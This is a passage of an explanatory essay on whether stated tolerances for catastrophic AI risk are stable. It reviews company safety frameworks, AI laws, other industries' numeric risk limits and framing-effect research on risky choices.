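# How stable are decision makers' stated tolerances for catastrophic AI risk?

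## What a stated risk tolerance is and what would make it stable

A stated risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a decision maker says they will accept. Regulators have long set such limits for industries where accidents can kill people. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

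Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now face the same kind of question. The harms include biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over AI systems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless mitigated.

Such a limit can guide decisions only if the people who set it would give roughly the same answer when the question is worded differently, asked by another method or asked in another month. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people's stated preferences are this stable since the late 1960s, and have often found that they are not.

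### Estimates, tolerances and thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk estimate is a factual judgment of how likely and how severe a harm would be, and it can be wrong. A risk tolerance is a value judgment about how much risk to accept, so no measurement could show that a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 is right. Whoever sets a tolerance has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how cautious to be when these quantities are uncertain.

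A risk threshold is a tolerance written as a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk thresholds because they can test a model more easily than they can estimate the harm it will cause. The stand-in is imperfect because the same capability is more dangerous when many malicious people have access to the model or society is poorly prepared. The terms are also used inconsistently. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for limits that were really about capabilities.

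Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk. A developer or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers extra safety measures. Stating the limit in expected deaths or dollars allows a direct comparison across domains, whereas a company that sets its limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may accept far more risk in one than in the other without noticing. Setting the limit before measuring the risk also helps because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know how large it is.

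The main objection to a firm limit on catastrophic AI risk is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies held to a limit have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform, but not determine, capability thresholds and release decisions. They add that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the risk thresholds.

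A developer that publishes only capability thresholds is still choosing a risk tolerance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the assessors reason that a company will operate with some tolerance whether or not it states one, and they treat each capability threshold in one company's framework as an implicit tolerance. They still give the company a score of 4 percent for setting a tolerance, because terms such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" leave the level to its discretion.

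Any tolerance also needs a reference point. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "absolute risk" for the risk that would exist if all developers had models and practices like its own. Marginal risk is the risk that one developer adds to what already exists because of other developers. Some developers measure marginal risk by comparing a new model with human performance, while others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). If the baseline moves up with each release, total risk can grow without anyone exceeding a marginal limit. For example, ten successive releases that each add a risk of 1 in 10,000 would all pass a marginal limit of 1 in 5,000, but together they would add about 1 in 1,000.

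### The decision rule

In its simplest form, a risk threshold enters a decision through one comparison. Let *p* be the estimated probability that releasing a model will lead to a particular catastrophe within a particular period. Let *t* be the highest probability of that catastrophe that the developer will accept. The rule is then:

*Proceed if p ≤ t.*

Suppose that a developer's analysts put *p* at 1 in 2,000 and that its board has set *t* at 1 in 1,000. The estimate is below the tolerance, so the release goes ahead. Now suppose that the analysts were too optimistic by a factor of ten and should have said 1 in 200. Or suppose that the analysts were right, but that the board would have answered 1 in 10,000 if someone had put the question differently. In either case, the estimate would have been five times the tolerance, and the developer should have stopped.

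The decision depends only on the ratio of *p* to *t*. In the example the ratio is one half, so if the estimate is too low or the tolerance too high by more than a factor of two, correcting the error would reverse the decision. Errors in the opposite direction wouldn't change this decision, but in other cases they could block a release that should have gone ahead. Koessler and colleagues call unreliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds, but by this arithmetic an unreliable tolerance does just as much damage.

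An error in a stated tolerance is harder to detect than an error in a probability estimate. Given enough cases, analysts can check whether their estimates are calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 10 percent probability happen about 10 percent of the time. Catastrophes offer few cases, but probability estimates at least have this standard. A board's tolerance has no such standard, so no series of events could show that it was wrong by a factor of ten.

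Two stated risk tolerances are comparable only if they cover the same harms over the same period. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total risk they tolerated barely changed, from 90 to 100 in a million, but comparing only the 30 and the 100 would make it look as if their tolerance had more than tripled.

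Risk tolerance also depends on severity, because few decision makers would accept the same probability for a thousand deaths as for ten. The Dutch nuclear industry limits the annual probability of an accident that kills 10 × *N* people to 10⁻⁵/*N*². The limit is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths (*N* = 1) and 1 in a billion for a thousand (*N* = 100). A regulator who cared only about the expected number of deaths would have allowed 1 in 10 million for the larger accident. A full statement of tolerance is therefore often a curve showing the acceptable probability at each level of severity, and a developer that gives a single number for "catastrophe" has specified only one point on it.

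### Three tests of stability

No outside record exists to check a stated tolerance against, so researchers check whether a person's answers agree with one another. Two standard tests come from the theory of rational choice, which requires what Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, calls invariance. Description invariance means that equivalent descriptions of a choice get the same answer. A board that accepts "a 99.9 percent chance that nothing happens" should also accept "a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe". Procedure invariance means that equivalent methods of asking reveal the same preference. If a board member names 1 in 1,000 as the highest acceptable probability and is also given a list of proposed risks, they should accept those up to 1 in 1,000 and reject the rest.

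The remaining test is whether the same people would give the same answer a month later without new information. Psychologists usually measure this with test-retest reliability, the correlation between the answers that the same people give at two times. But this measure can miss changes in thresholds. If every member of a board doubled their tolerance between January and June, the correlation would be perfect even though the board would be accepting twice the risk.

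The condition about new information matters because people sometimes have good reasons to change their answers. Evidence that a model is more capable than its developer thought should change *p* but not *t*. Evidence that the model's benefits are greater, or that further safety measures would cost more, may properly change *t*, since a tolerance is partly a judgment about what makes a risk worth taking. A tolerance can be thought of as a rule that takes circumstances as inputs and gives a number as its output. It is stable if the rule stays the same, even if the number changes when the inputs do.

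Some cases are hard to classify. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model, a developer that counts marginal risk can keep its *t* and lower its *p*, because its own release now adds less risk. If it instead raises *t* because it fears falling behind, the change looks more like instability, unless it had said beforehand that competition would count. If it raises *t* only because the latest estimate came out slightly above the old limit, nothing relevant to the tolerance has changed. Koessler and colleagues hope to prevent this motivated reasoning by having companies set their limits in advance.

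A tolerance can pass all three tests and still be arbitrary, since someone could pick a number at random and repeat it for thirty years. Regulators do better than that, but Koessler and colleagues found that most of them seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few had weighed costs and benefits systematically. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits they surveyed run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Real differences in what the industries offer society must explain some of that 100,000-fold range, but probably not all of it.

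### Four accounts of what a tolerance is

How a stated tolerance should fare on these tests depends on where it comes from. It may report a preference the speaker already has. The economist Charles Plott gave this view its best-known form, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Plott held that each person has coherent preferences but may not act on them in an unfamiliar task. With enough incentive and experience, people discover what they want and make "considered choices". An executive who names 1 in 1,000 would then be reporting, with some error, a limit they already have. If the hypothesis is right, people's answers will vary less between wordings and between methods as they gain practice.

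Ferreira and Gravel acknowledge in *Revealing preference discovery* that the evidence for this is mixed. In several experiments, people's choices moved closer to the standards of rational choice as they gained experience. But Sugden and several colleagues found that violations of the standard theory of choice under risk often persisted when people repeated a task for real money.

A market experiment by Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, suggests one way experience can mislead. Over six rounds, 200 students in 32 small markets stated how much money they would require to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with a soft drink. Tufano assigned the students to markets at random, so if their bids reflected existing tastes, the average bid should have been about the same in every market throughout. Differences between markets accounted for 17 percent of the variation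 in bids in the first round and 57 percent in the sixth. The students had drifted towards the price in their own market, although other people's bids gave them no information about how much they would dislike the drink.

Even if Plott's hypothesis is right, it gives little reason to expect stated tolerances for catastrophic AI risk to be stable. Nobody can practise accepting catastrophes and learn from the results, so these tolerances will probably resemble the erratic early answers more than the considered later ones.

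Slovic argues instead that people often construct a preference while answering the question. When the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, he argues, people have no "master list" from which to read off an answer. They may start from a convenient number and adjust it, rely on whichever feature seems most important, or look for a reason they could defend to others. On this account, different wordings and methods bring different considerations to mind, so answers will differ systematically between them, and averaging over many people will not remove the difference.

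It also implies that people who give conflicting answers may have no underlying true answer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described something similar in a 2015 email exchange that Sugden later published. When he and his colleagues told people that they had given conflicting answers to two versions of a problem about saving lives, these people were "dumbfounded", and neither answer struck them as closer to what they really wanted. Kahneman described the observation as informal, so it is suggestive at most.

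A constructed preference need not be worthless. Slovic cites earlier work in which he, Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein urged designers of value surveys to act like architects building something defensible rather than archaeologists uncovering what is already there. On this view, the quality of a stated tolerance depends on the quality of the procedure that produced it. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, attribute a middle position to most researchers, which is that people construct their preferences when they are new to a domain. Everyone is new to AI catastrophe, so this position and Slovic's lead to much the same expectations here.

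Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, propose more specifically that the first number people state is largely arbitrary and the later ones are consistent with it. In their best-known experiment, they showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random device determined which of the two answers would count for an actual sale, so the students had reason to answer honestly.

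Students whose social security digits were in the top fifth were willing to pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth, although the digits should have made no difference. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which item was worth more, but not how much either was worth.

Ariely and colleagues then tested unpleasant noises, which have no market price and which participants could hear before setting a price. In an experiment with 132 participants, those who had first considered hearing the noise again for 50 cents later demanded about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents demanded about 40. Both groups asked for more money when the noise was longer, and the gap did not close over nine trials. In another experiment, each participant was given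 three different starting amounts, and the first influenced the final price more than the most recent one did.

Ariely and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people begin with a range of acceptable values. When a question falls inside that range, they still have to answer, and their answer becomes a precedent for later ones. If the same is true of AI risk, a board that happened to begin its discussion at 1 in 1,000 would end up with different limits from one that began at 1 in 100,000. Each board would set stricter limits for worse harms and would stand by its numbers a year later. Either set of limits would look orderly on its own, so an auditor would have to compare the two to see that they were arbitrary.

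It is uncertain how far the result carries over. Tufano used the same kind of starting figure in the vinegar experiment, with amounts from 5 pence to £1.25, and found no significant effect. He suspected that this was because his students answered a list of yes-or-no questions about prices, while those of Ariely and colleagues had to come up with a figure themselves. If he is right, the first number's influence depends on how the question is asked. In the study by Ariely and colleagues, the starting figure changed the price people put on the noise but not how annoying they ranked it among other nuisances, such as missing a bus. People may therefore be more reliable when they rank catastrophes than when they say how much risk of each they would accept.

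Finally, a stated tolerance may be a public commitment rather than a report of a preference. A speed limit, for example, binds drivers whether or not any official believes that exact speed is the boundary of acceptable danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes close to this view when it argues that setting thresholds in advance creates accountability and prevents ad hoc safety decisions. These benefits would exist even if no judgment about acceptable risk lay behind the thresholds, though the paper does not deny that one does.

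If thresholds are commitments, experiments on wording reveal little about them once they are published. We should expect amendments when compliance becomes expensive, unless an outsider can penalise the change. This is compatible with the other accounts, because a board may construct a number in a meeting, or take it from a consultant's first slide, and only then turn it into a promise. But a company that cannot easily change *t* in public can still revise *p* in private, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed limit strengthens the incentive to do so. The company could then accept more and more risk without changing its published tolerance.

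## What laboratories and governments have said they will tolerate

The published limits on catastrophic AI risk mostly describe a harm or a capability. Companies name the capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards, and legislators define how many deaths or how much damage would count as a catastrophe. None of the main company frameworks, codes or laws sets a probability of catastrophe above which a developer must stop. Someone therefore has to supply that maximum, *t* in the decision rule, each time a decision comes up.

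### Company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current after updating its policy page on December 2. The policy pairs capability thresholds with arguments that a developer should be able to make. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Once a model reaches it, the developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. Other thresholds cover novel chemical and biological weapons, the automation of research, and AI systems that might sabotage the organisations that rely on them.

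In its policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as one example, and gives no number of deaths. The closest it comes is a footnote on novel weapons, which refers to consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The policy's numbers concern capability. A model would cross the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause.

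The phrase "significantly more likely" is compatible with very different tolerances. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 10,000 without the model and 2 in 10,000 with it. One reviewer may call the increase significant because the chance has doubled, while another may call it insignificant because the chance has risen by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

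Anthropic presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone. It promises that if it is clearly ahead of every competitor in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make the strong argument. Otherwise, it explains in regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports rate many risks in words, such as "low" and "very unlikely" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, but if the case depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve.

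Anthropic has said in advance that it will take competition into account, so loosening its standard under competitive pressure would not by itself show that its tolerance was unstable. But outsiders would struggle to tell a planned adjustment from a change of mind, because the policy does not specify how far the standard may loosen.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a severe harm as one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High biological threshold if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI says it will not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk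 of severe harm. For Critical models, it also requires safeguards during development, and says it will halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can follow a careless competitor, but what counts as "meaningfully" is again a matter of judgment. The April 2025 version is still the latest published, but OpenAI is rewriting it,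 according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026).

OpenAI has also published much lower severity figures. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The older framework's figures, "thousands" of deaths and "hundreds of billions" of dollars, are at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for damage. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

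Yet the capability limits hardly differ between the two documents. The newer document's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the older framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, and its upper tiers for biological weapons repeat High and Critical. If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from a limit on risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, such a large change in severity would probably have moved at least some of them. The same capabilities might happen to make the risk unacceptable at both scales, but OpenAI has published no calculation showing this. In the newer document, OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for most of its risk categories, and that it deploys a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", but it does not say what those levels are.

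Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the developer adds further protections. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds "tracked capability levels" in some domains. Google DeepMind (2025), which maintains the framework, says that its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but it gives no number for deciding which risks are acceptable. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of the changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

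*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with published policies. It puts capability thresholds first among the elements the policies share.

The documents do not fix a probability, so a few executives and advisers judge how much risk is tolerable when each decision arises. They could become stricter or more lenient over the years even if words such as "strong", "sufficiently" and "acceptable" stay in the framework. Their judgments may also depend on how their staff describe the risk to them.

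### Codes and laws

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 let companies choose what kind of risk threshold to set, such as a probability, a number of deaths or a description of a capability. The signatories agreed to explain how they had chosen their thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set criteria for accepting "systemic" risks, the large-scale risks that come with the most capable models, and may go ahead only if they judge those risks acceptable. The criteria are normally measurable tiers of model capability, and companies may add estimates of the risk itself. METR (2025) has turned these requirements into a template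 with a section headed "Risk acceptance determination". A company that fills it in has to explain how it will decide that a risk is acceptable, but it still chooses how much risk to accept.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition sets no probability threshold beyond the words "foreseeable" and "material." The figure of 50 determines which risks a company must address in its framework, not how many deaths legislators consider tolerable.

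The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, which has no such ban.

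In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that posed a catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Officials would first have to establish that the threat was imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The bill would also override much state law, which is one reason Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that it would be better than passing nothing. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on thresholds came directly from California law and that it might be time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

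Although the wording may be the same, California uses the figure to determine what companies must write about, while the draft bill uses it to help determine when the government may intervene. The bill also requires the threat to be imminent, which makes intervention much harder. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people next year. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, yet officials might be unable to call the threat imminent. They could more easily act against a near-certain threat to 51 people. The bill's severity threshold comes from California, but the added imminence test implies a far higher tolerance for unlikely disasters.

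The table compares the documents. None of them states an acceptable probability.

| Document | Severity | Capability limit | Test for going ahead or intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | "Catastrophic", in its plain meaning | Four thresholds | "Strong argument" recommended; benefits must justify risks |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High and Critical, in three areas | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
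| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | Tiers for most risks | Remaining risk within "acceptable levels" |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | "Severe" | Critical capability levels | Company judges the risk acceptable |
| Seoul commitments | "Severe" | Company's choice | Risks stay below the company's thresholds |
| EU Code of Practice | "Systemic", with no single figure | Tiers set by the company | Company judges and justifies acceptance |
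| California SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Company's choice | None; company must publish a framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion | None | No "unreasonable risk" |
| Draft US bill, October 2026 | As in California | None | Government may block if the threat is imminent and no alternative exists |

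Governments and companies have largely left it to each other to set a number for acceptable risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Those rules now require companies to write frameworks and set their own thresholds. OpenAI's legal framework uses the same figures for deaths and damage as California's law, but the law lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

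### How evaluators graded the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, graded twelve company frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They explained every score and suggested improvements for each. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

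Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions, whether quantitative or qualitative. The difficulty of estimating small probabilities explains only part of this result, because a company that distrusted such estimates could still have described specific outcomes or situations it would refuse to risk.

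The assessors also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent overall and 75 percent for governance, but only 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes tolerance. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they would find little to copy on tolerance.

These scores depend on the assessors' judgment and on the standard they chose, which came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the assessors. A reader who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for AI would weigh the criteria differently. The assessors graded what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do, and they looked more at whether commitments were present than at how good they were. They also suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic and Google have since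 revised their frameworks, but the finding about tolerance still applies because the current versions rely on the same kind of language.

The assessors' main argument for an explicit tolerance is that it lets outsiders see when a company's standards weaken. If a company raises its limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, it has clearly become ten times more tolerant, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had described both levels only as "acceptable".

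### Industries that state a number

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), regards an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers (*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, 2001). For members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, it regards a risk above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, the same figures the nuclear regulator uses. Between these levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

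The HSE also proposed treating an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. California's AI law sets a similar severity threshold but doesn't specify a probability.

The Dutch nuclear formula described earlier gives a limit of 1 in 2.5 million per year for an accident that kills 50 people, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure. Part of the gap arises because the British figure marks the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and operators must still reduce smaller risks where they reasonably can. Even so, the two governments have set very different limits for the same number of deaths, so a law that gives only the severity of an accident could be consistent with either.

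The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on risks that people already face. Under these goals, accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to an average nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Americans' annual risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, so the limit is about 5 in 10 million a year. A matching goal for cancer comes to about 2 in a million. The 0.1 percent figure is a value judgment, but readers can easily understand it and argue for a different one.

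Aviation regulators used the accident record to set their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. At the time, serious accidents happened about once in every million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of 1 in 10 million flight-hours for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them. The figure of 100 was the only one not based on the record, and they described it as arbitrary.

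AI regulators could not easily repeat the aviation calculation, because they have no rate of catastrophic accidents to start from. They could more easily borrow the nuclear approach and say, for example, that frontier AI should add no more than 0.1 percent to the existing annual risk of a pandemic that kills millions. They would still need estimates of the existing risk and the added risk to check whether developers complied, but they could state the tolerance before those estimates were reliable.

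### The history of "one in a million"

A numerical limit can also last for decades without much reasoning behind it. Many American rules on cancer-causing chemicals treat a lifetime risk of 1 in a million as negligible. The toxicologist Kathryn Kelly traced the history of this figure in a 1991 conference paper, *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*.

In 1961, Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute proposed a way to estimate safe doses of carcinogens from animal tests. Their method needed a definition of "safe", so they suggested a risk of 1 in 100 million, which they called "virtual safety". They accepted that others might prefer a different figure. According to Kelly, Mantel later said they had pulled the number out of a hat.

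In 1973, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed using a risk of 1 in 100 million to regulate residues of animal drugs in food. By 1977 it had decided that this was needlessly strict, and its final rule used 1 in a million, a limit 100 times looser. The FDA meant the new figure as a screening level at which the risk was essentially zero.

Other authorities then adopted the number for other purposes. In 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency made it the starting point for deciding how thoroughly to clean up hazardous waste sites, though it allowed risks of up to 1 in 10,000. That same year, Congress wrote it into the Clean Air Act as a trigger for considering tighter limits on toxic emissions. Kelly found that agencies applied the number unevenly, depending partly on how dangerous the public thought a source was.

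Regulators have repeated the figure of 1 in a million for almost half a century, so it would do well on a test of stability over time. It resembles the prices in the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, where an arbitrary first figure led to orderly later answers. But the same figure has not always given the same protection. In 1979, the FDA proposed replacing Mantel and Bryan's method with one that assumes risk rises in proportion to dose. The new method generally gives higher estimates of risk at low doses, so the permitted residues would have fallen while the official tolerance stayed the same. A company could likewise weaken protection without changing its stated tolerance, by adopting a more optimistic way of estimating risk.

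People also use "one in a million" for different quantities. The American figure is usually the risk over a lifetime, while the HSE's is the risk in a single year. Over a lifetime of 70 years, the American limit comes to about 1 in 70 million per year, which is 70 times stricter than the HSE's.

Both figures limit the risk to an individual and ignore whether many people would die together, so they are poor guides to an AI catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, an annual probability of 1 in a million would put each person's risk at the HSE's broadly acceptable level. But with 8 billion people alive, it would also mean 8,000 expected deaths a year and a chance that humanity would have no future. The FDA chose 1 in a million for drug residues in meat, so a developer that adopted the figure because it sounded cautious would be using a limit set for a different kind of risk.

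## How the description of a risk changes what people accept

The way a risk is described can change how much of it people accept, without giving them any new facts. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a failure of description invariance. AI companies are exposed to it because their staff can usually give executives several accurate descriptions of the same risk.

### The disease problem

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programs:

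- Program A would save 200 people.
- Program B had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

Most of them, 72 percent, chose A. Another group of 155 read the same story but saw the options in terms of deaths:

- Under program C, 400 people would die.
- Under program D, there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would.

This time 78 percent chose the gamble, D, compared with the 28 percent who chose B, the gamble in the first version. Only the wording differed. A and C have the same outcome, because if 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, and B and D are also identical. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

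### How prospect theory explains it

Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Tversky and Kahneman's alternative, prospect theory, changes both parts of this calculation. An option that gives outcome *x* with probability *p* and outcome *y* with probability *q* has the value

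*π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)*

Here *v* measures how good or bad an outcome feels compared with what the person treats as neutral, called the reference point. Each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. Losses hurt more than equal gains please, which is known as loss aversion. The function *π* converts probabilities into decision weights. People give low probabilities too much weight, and moderate and high ones too little.

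In the disease problem, the wording changes readers' reference point. "Saved" encourages them to start from a world in which all 600 people die, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" encourages them to start from one in which nobody has died.

Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a gain is the square root of the number of lives saved, the value of a loss is minus the square root of the number of deaths, and people weigh probabilities correctly. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so people prefer the sure option. When the same options are described as losses, 400 certain deaths have a value of −20 and a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths has a value of −16.3, so people prefer the gamble. The same diminishing sensitivity makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses.

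Loss aversion doesn't change the choice in this example. Doubling the weight of every loss gives the gamble a value of −32.7 and the alternative −40, so the gamble is still preferred. Loss aversion matters when one option combines gains with losses, as releasing an AI model does.

The disease problem also involves much larger probabilities than most discussions of AI catastrophe. Underweighting a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths makes the gamble more attractive, but overweighting a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe would make people more cautious. Prospect theory predicts that the frame will matter, but at very low probabilities this caution can counteract the tendency to take risks to avoid losses. A board therefore won't necessarily gamble whenever its staff describe the options as losses.

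### How large the effect is

Later studies have reproduced the effect, though usually at a smaller size. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem and other classic experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They estimated a standardised effect of 0.60 for the disease problem, about half the original 1.13. If half of all participants chose the gamble, an effect of 0.60 would mean that about 37 percent chose it in one version and 63 percent in the other.

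*The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (Kühberger, 1998) pooled 136 papers and found an average effect of about 0.3. On the same assumption, that is a shift from 43 to 57 percent. The papers used many different tasks, some of them very unlike the disease problem.

A risk tolerance is a value judgment, so evidence about moral judgments is also relevant. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, found an effect size of 0.50 when different people saw the positive and negative framings. There were signs of publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the estimate.

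Even the smaller figures could matter to a company. If a board's votes shifted by 14 percentage points, roughly one vote in seven would change, enough to reverse a close decision.

### Politicians, officials and physicians

Most participants in framing experiments have been students or members of the public, who rarely make decisions about mass casualties. Framing might affect public officials less, because they have more experience and have to defend their decisions.

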